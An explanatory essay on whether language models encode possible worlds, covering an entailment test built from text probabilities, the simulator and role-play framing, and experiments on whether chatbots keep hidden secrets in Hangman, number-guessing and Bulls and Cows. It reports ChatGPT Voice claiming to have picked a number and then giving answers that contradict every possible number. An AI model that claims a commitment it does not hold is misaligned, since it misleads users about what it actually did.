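Only speakers in the third world say "John has two cats". The texts "John has two cats. John has a cat." and "John has two cats. John has two cats." both have probability 0.2 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.022, so having two cats entails having a cat. "John has a cat. John has two cats." also has probability 0.022, but "John has a cat. John has a cat." has probability 0.3 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/9 = 0.097, because speakers in the one-cat world can say it too. These probabilities differ, so having a cat does not entail having two. "John has no cats. John has a cat." has probability zero, since no world allows both sentences.

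The test's results don't depend on what share of speakers holds each belief. If 10 percent of speakers believed that John had no cats, 10 percent that he had one and 80 percent that he had two, both probabilities in the first pair would be 0.089, and those in the second would be 0.089 and 0.114. The test would give the same results, even if every speaker were wrong about John. A model could therefore contain complete information about which statements follow from which without containing any about how many cats people usually have.

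### More realistic speakers

People don't pick true sentences at random. Merrill and colleagues' second model follows Grice, whose maxim of quantity explains why writers leave out the obvious. A speaker who has said x now says y with a probability proportional to

exp(α × information that y adds after x − cost of saying y)

where α sets how much the speaker cares about being informative, and the cost might be the length of y. If x entails y, then y adds nothing and only its cost remains. The same is true if the speaker says y twice. The test becomes

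P(x y) / P(x, end) = P(y y) / P(y, end)

Suppose that speakers are 150 times less likely to repeat "John has a cat" than to stop. After "John has two cats", they should then also be 150 times less likely to add "John has a cat" than to stop.

This assumes that speakers write only what they believe, that listeners take in every sentence the first time, and that the model has learned the distribution perfectly. Estimating the distribution by counting sentences in a real collection of text would fall far short of the last condition. Merrill and colleagues estimate that testing four-word sentences this way would take about 10¹⁰ training sentences, roughly what GPT-3 had, and that testing ten-word sentences would take about 10¹⁷. A neural network can generalise to sentences it has not seen, but the test also requires the probability of a sentence followed by itself. Such repetitions are so rare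 in ordinary text that errors in their predicted probabilities barely affect the training loss.

They tried the test on an artificial language with three worlds and seven possible utterances, in which simulated speakers followed the theory exactly. Even a simple model, which predicts each utterance from the previous two, did better than chance at telling entailed pairs from the rest.

### The test on real models

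Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, applied the test to natural sentences and to models from GPT-2 to Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. They turned the equation into a score by taking logarithms:

log P(x y) − log P(x, end) − log P(y y) + log P(y, end)

In theory, a sentence pair should score about zero if the first sentence entails the second, and higher if it doesn't. On four broad collections of sentence pairs, the score separated the two groups better than chance and better than sentence length did, but in the wrong direction. Entailed sentences tended to be more probable as continuations, although in theory they should be less probable. Models that predicted text better also separated the groups better, and in a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the test with its direction reversed improved throughout training.

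The original version of the test worked better than the reversed one for sentences built around "and" and "or", and mostly did for numbers. On the broad collections, the reversed pattern remained when the researchers left out contradictory pairs.

To find out why, they looked for sentences that follow from the five sentences before them. After manual checks, the share of such sentences ranged from 0.24 percent in Wikipedia to 1.88 percent in a collection of news articles. Speakers who avoided redundancy as strictly as the theory requires would produce at most about one such sentence in 22,000. About 44 percent of the sentences they found repeated something, often for emphasis, and 36 percent were summaries or conclusions. One restaurant reviewer spent several sentences on watery oysters and then added "Fairly disappointed in the oysters."

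Assuming that listeners sometimes miss a sentence did not explain the reversal. Merrill and colleagues think it might occur because writers explain their conclusions. A conclusion is easier to take in after the reasons for it, so a writer who has given the reasons becomes more likely to state it. They haven't shown that this predicts which constructions follow the original test, and they note that errors in the models' probabilities could also cause the reversal. The original theory also has a gap, since a pair of sentences that almost contradict each other can score zero too.

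The result gives mixed support to the possible-worlds reading. Text probabilities carry information about how the truth of one sentence bears on the truth of another. But extracting that information requires an accurate theory of when people bother to say things, and the best-developed theory predicted the wrong sign on most of the material.

### Branching stories and simulated characters

Other writers got the idea of possible worlds from sampling a model repeatedly. In *Multiversal views on language models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) describe a writing tool they built on GPT-3 that keeps several continuations of a passage and continues each of them, so a story branches into a tree. They call language models "multiverse generators" and compare the tree to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs on some branch.

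They give two reasons why branches differ. The first, which they call dynamic multiplicity, is that a situation can develop in several ways. For example, the hero may or may not escape. The second, interpretational multiplicity, is that the passage may leave the present situation open, so that a mysterious mentor may already be good or evil. The opening passage is true both in worlds where the mentor is good and in worlds where the mentor is evil, and the continuation rules some of these worlds out.

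A branch of this tree is still a description, not a world, because it leaves most facts about a world unspecified, however long it grows. Two branches can also describe the same events, as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop was bought by the teacher" do, so we can't count possible worlds by counting branches.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, apply a similar picture to chatbots, using an idea they credit to the writer Janus. The model and its sampling procedure form a simulator, and the characters whose words it generates are simulacra. On this view, the simulator is distinct from its characters, as the law of gravity is from the planets, and has none of their beliefs or goals. The text moves forward step by step, and the picture doesn't require the network to contain a miniature Earth that it updates. Shanahan and colleagues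 take no position on whether the network represents the characters explicitly.

This account makes sense of some false statements. A chatbot whose training text ends before Argentina won the 2022 men's football World Cup may name France, the 2018 winner, as world champion, just as a well-informed person would have in 2021.

### Did the model choose an object?

Shanahan and colleagues' best-known argument concerns the game of 20 questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other asks yes-or-no questions about it. A chatbot can agree to think of an object, but in their view it does not settle on one. It produces answers that fit its earlier answers, and every object that still fits remains a candidate. They call this probability distribution over candidates a superposition.

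The evidence is a thought experiment that anyone can try, in which a chatbot is supposed to think of an object and a player asks questions to guess it. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object, such as a violin. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a teapot instead, which may also fit all the earlier answers. A person who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one both times.

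Different answers suggest that the model had made no choice, but it could also give identical answers without having made one. A model with a strong preference for violins would name one every time, and a model that always outputs its most probable token would also repeat its answer. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) gives a firmer argument, based on how chat systems store conversations. A server caches data while it processes a chat, but the chat's tokens and the model's fixed parameters completely determine that data. Chance enters only when the system samples a token, so a random choice that never became a token leaves no trace for the next turn.

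Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) proved this in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. Suppose "jazz" and "fuzz" both fit a game of Hangman so far, and the player guesses the letter J. The right reply depends on which word is the secret. A model whose only input is the public conversation has the same reply probabilities in both cases, so it can't reliably reply correctly in both.

The proof assumes that either word could have been the secret after the same conversation. A model that always chose "jazz" could answer consistently from its parameters alone, and so could one that derived the word from the exact phrasing of the user's first message, though opponents would soon learn to beat the model that always chose "jazz". The architecture therefore excludes a fresh, random choice that is never written down, but not every kind of fixed secret.

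### Tests of fixed secrets

Baldelli and colleagues tested the idea with Hangman and a medical exercise in which the model plays a patient with an undisclosed illness. They split each game into branches after four turns. In one branch, they had the model reveal its secret. In the others, they asked whether the secret was a given candidate, using five that all fitted the game so far, including the revealed one. The model passed if it had not already given the secret away and said "yes" to the revealed candidate and "no" to the rest. Each figure below is the share of 50 games passed.

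| | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, public text only | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Hangman, private reasoning kept | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Hangman, short private notes | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |
| Patient, public text only | 2% | 26% | 12% | 14% |
| Patient, private reasoning kept | 66% | 54% | 16% | 82% |
| Patient, short private notes | 70% | 96% | 18% | 56% |

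The models almost always failed at Hangman when they had nowhere private to write, either by accepting several words or by rejecting all of them. They mostly passed once their reasoning or a short set of notes carried over between turns. The patient exercise was harder, and they sometimes failed it even when they had a place to keep the secret.

In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models, now old, to think of a number from 1 to 10. In separate conversations, they then asked whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. If a model really picks one number and answers honestly, the probabilities of "yes" to the ten questions must add up to 1, whichever numbers it favours. For eleven of the models the sum was below 0.05, because they almost always answered "no", which is the best guess for every question if each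 number has a 10 percent chance.

Two models had sums close to 1. One was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, at 1.085, but this was probably luck, because its sum was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20. The researchers can reject a fixed choice when the sum is far from 1, but a sum of 1 doesn't prove that there was one.

### Does the described world stay consistent?

A text that doesn't contradict itself can describe possible worlds without singling one out. Models adjust their probabilities to what a text has established. In the canary story, a girl's "little beak" became more probable once she had dressed up for Halloween. Staying consistent over many turns is harder, and games make failures easy to detect.

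On 26 November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games of Bulls and Cows with ChatGPT Voice as the host. The host picks a number with five different digits and, after each guess, says how many digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere in the number. There are 27,216 possible numbers, so a computer can check after every answer which of them remain. In every game, ChatGPT claimed to have picked a number, but its answers ruled out all 27,216, at turns 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7.

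Up to that point, the answers had narrowed the possibilities about as fast as an honest host's would. In one game, the first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number. The researchers guessed it, and ChatGPT replied that just two digits were in the right place. In four games, ChatGPT named a number at the end that contradicted most of its own answers. In the fifth, it said it had forgotten the number.

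In simulations of the game, a host that respected its earlier answers on 95 percent of turns still contradicted itself in 12 percent of games, and one that did so on 80 percent of turns contradicted itself in 41 percent. ChatGPT Voice's results best fitted a host that respected its earlier answers on about 30 percent of turns. This estimate is rough because it comes from only five games, all played in Turkish on one account in one day, and the voice product may not do as well as a written assistant that reasons before answering.

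The simulations also show that a host can answer consistently without committing to a secret number. One simulated host had no secret. For each answer, it picked a number at random from those that still fit its earlier answers and scored the guess against that number. It never contradicted itself, and players needed 5.92 guesses on average, the same as against an honest host. No one could tell from the answers which host was which. Even a perfectly consistent story may therefore have had details that were undecided until they were written, as often happens when people write novels.

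Missing memory explains only part of the inconsistency. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o think of one of 60 objects and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. The model avoided contradicting itself in 13.5 percent of 200 games. When the researchers told it the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings by properties such as weight and size, the share rose only to 27.5 percent. Since the object was then fixed and visible, most of those games must have failed because of errors in comparing objects. Huang and colleagues still regard the lack of a hidden object as the main problem.

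*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) tested a closely related skill, predicting how actions change the state of a text game. GPT-4 did impressively but was unreliable. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do much better at both tasks, as they do on other tests that require long calculations.

### What gives a world its weight?

Even if every continuation were consistent, the share of continuations in which something happens would not be its event probability. In Merrill and colleagues' formula, the weight P(w) is the share of speakers who hold the beliefs w. If many people wrongly believed that John had two cats, the two-cat world would have a large weight. For fiction, the formula must also count the worlds that writers only pretend to describe, and those worlds depend on what makes a good story.

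Suppose one lottery ticket in ten million wins the jackpot, but 30 percent of the stories in which somebody checks a ticket are about winners (both numbers are invented). A model that predicted text perfectly would write a win in about 300 of every 1,000 continuations of such a scene. Each of those continuations describes something that can happen, but 30 percent overstates how often tickets win by a factor of three million.

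Huang and colleagues found that the August 2024 version of GPT-4o said "yes" 60.5 percent of the time when asked whether its number from 1 to 10 was 7, and never when asked whether it was 1. People also favour 7 when they pick a number. If the ten numbers stand for ten kinds of world, the model weighted them roughly by human habit, whereas a fair draw would have given each 10 percent.

The entailment test works with any positive weights, so even a model that passed it perfectly would give no reason to trust them.

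### What post-training changes

Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models, and Merrill and colleagues caution that their theory may apply less well after reinforcement learning from human feedback. An assistant's probabilities are no longer meant to be an average over many speakers' worlds.

Sampled worlds then become less varied. An assistant that nearly always names a violin in 20 questions may look as if it had chosen the violin at the start, even though training has only concentrated its probability on that answer. Kocakir and Ugurdag mention that the secrets models chose in Baldelli and colleagues' study fell within a narrow range, and they recommend letting a random number generator choose the secret instead.

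Assistants that reason can also fix a detail by writing it in their hidden reasoning. Many systems have discarded this text after each turn, but newer Claude models keep it by default, and OpenAI lets developers keep it. If the model writes the detail there and the system keeps it, the detail is as fixed as anything in the visible chat. The world that the conversation describes is then more definite than the user can tell, although nearly everything about it is still open.

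Post-training also changes what users take the text to be about. A reader can enjoy a base model's story about a summit without asking whether the summit happened, but an assistant that answers a factual question is making a claim about the actual world. An assistant that says "I have picked a number" is also making such a claim. If no number exists anywhere in the system, the claim is false, even if the assistant's later answers are consistent with each other.

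Kocakir and Ugurdag's remedy is to keep the secret outside the model, which makes the claim true. A program draws the number, stores it and scores each guess. Before the first guess, it publishes a hash, a digital fingerprint calculated from the number and some random data. At the end, it reveals the number and the random data so the player can recalculate the hash and check that the number never changed.
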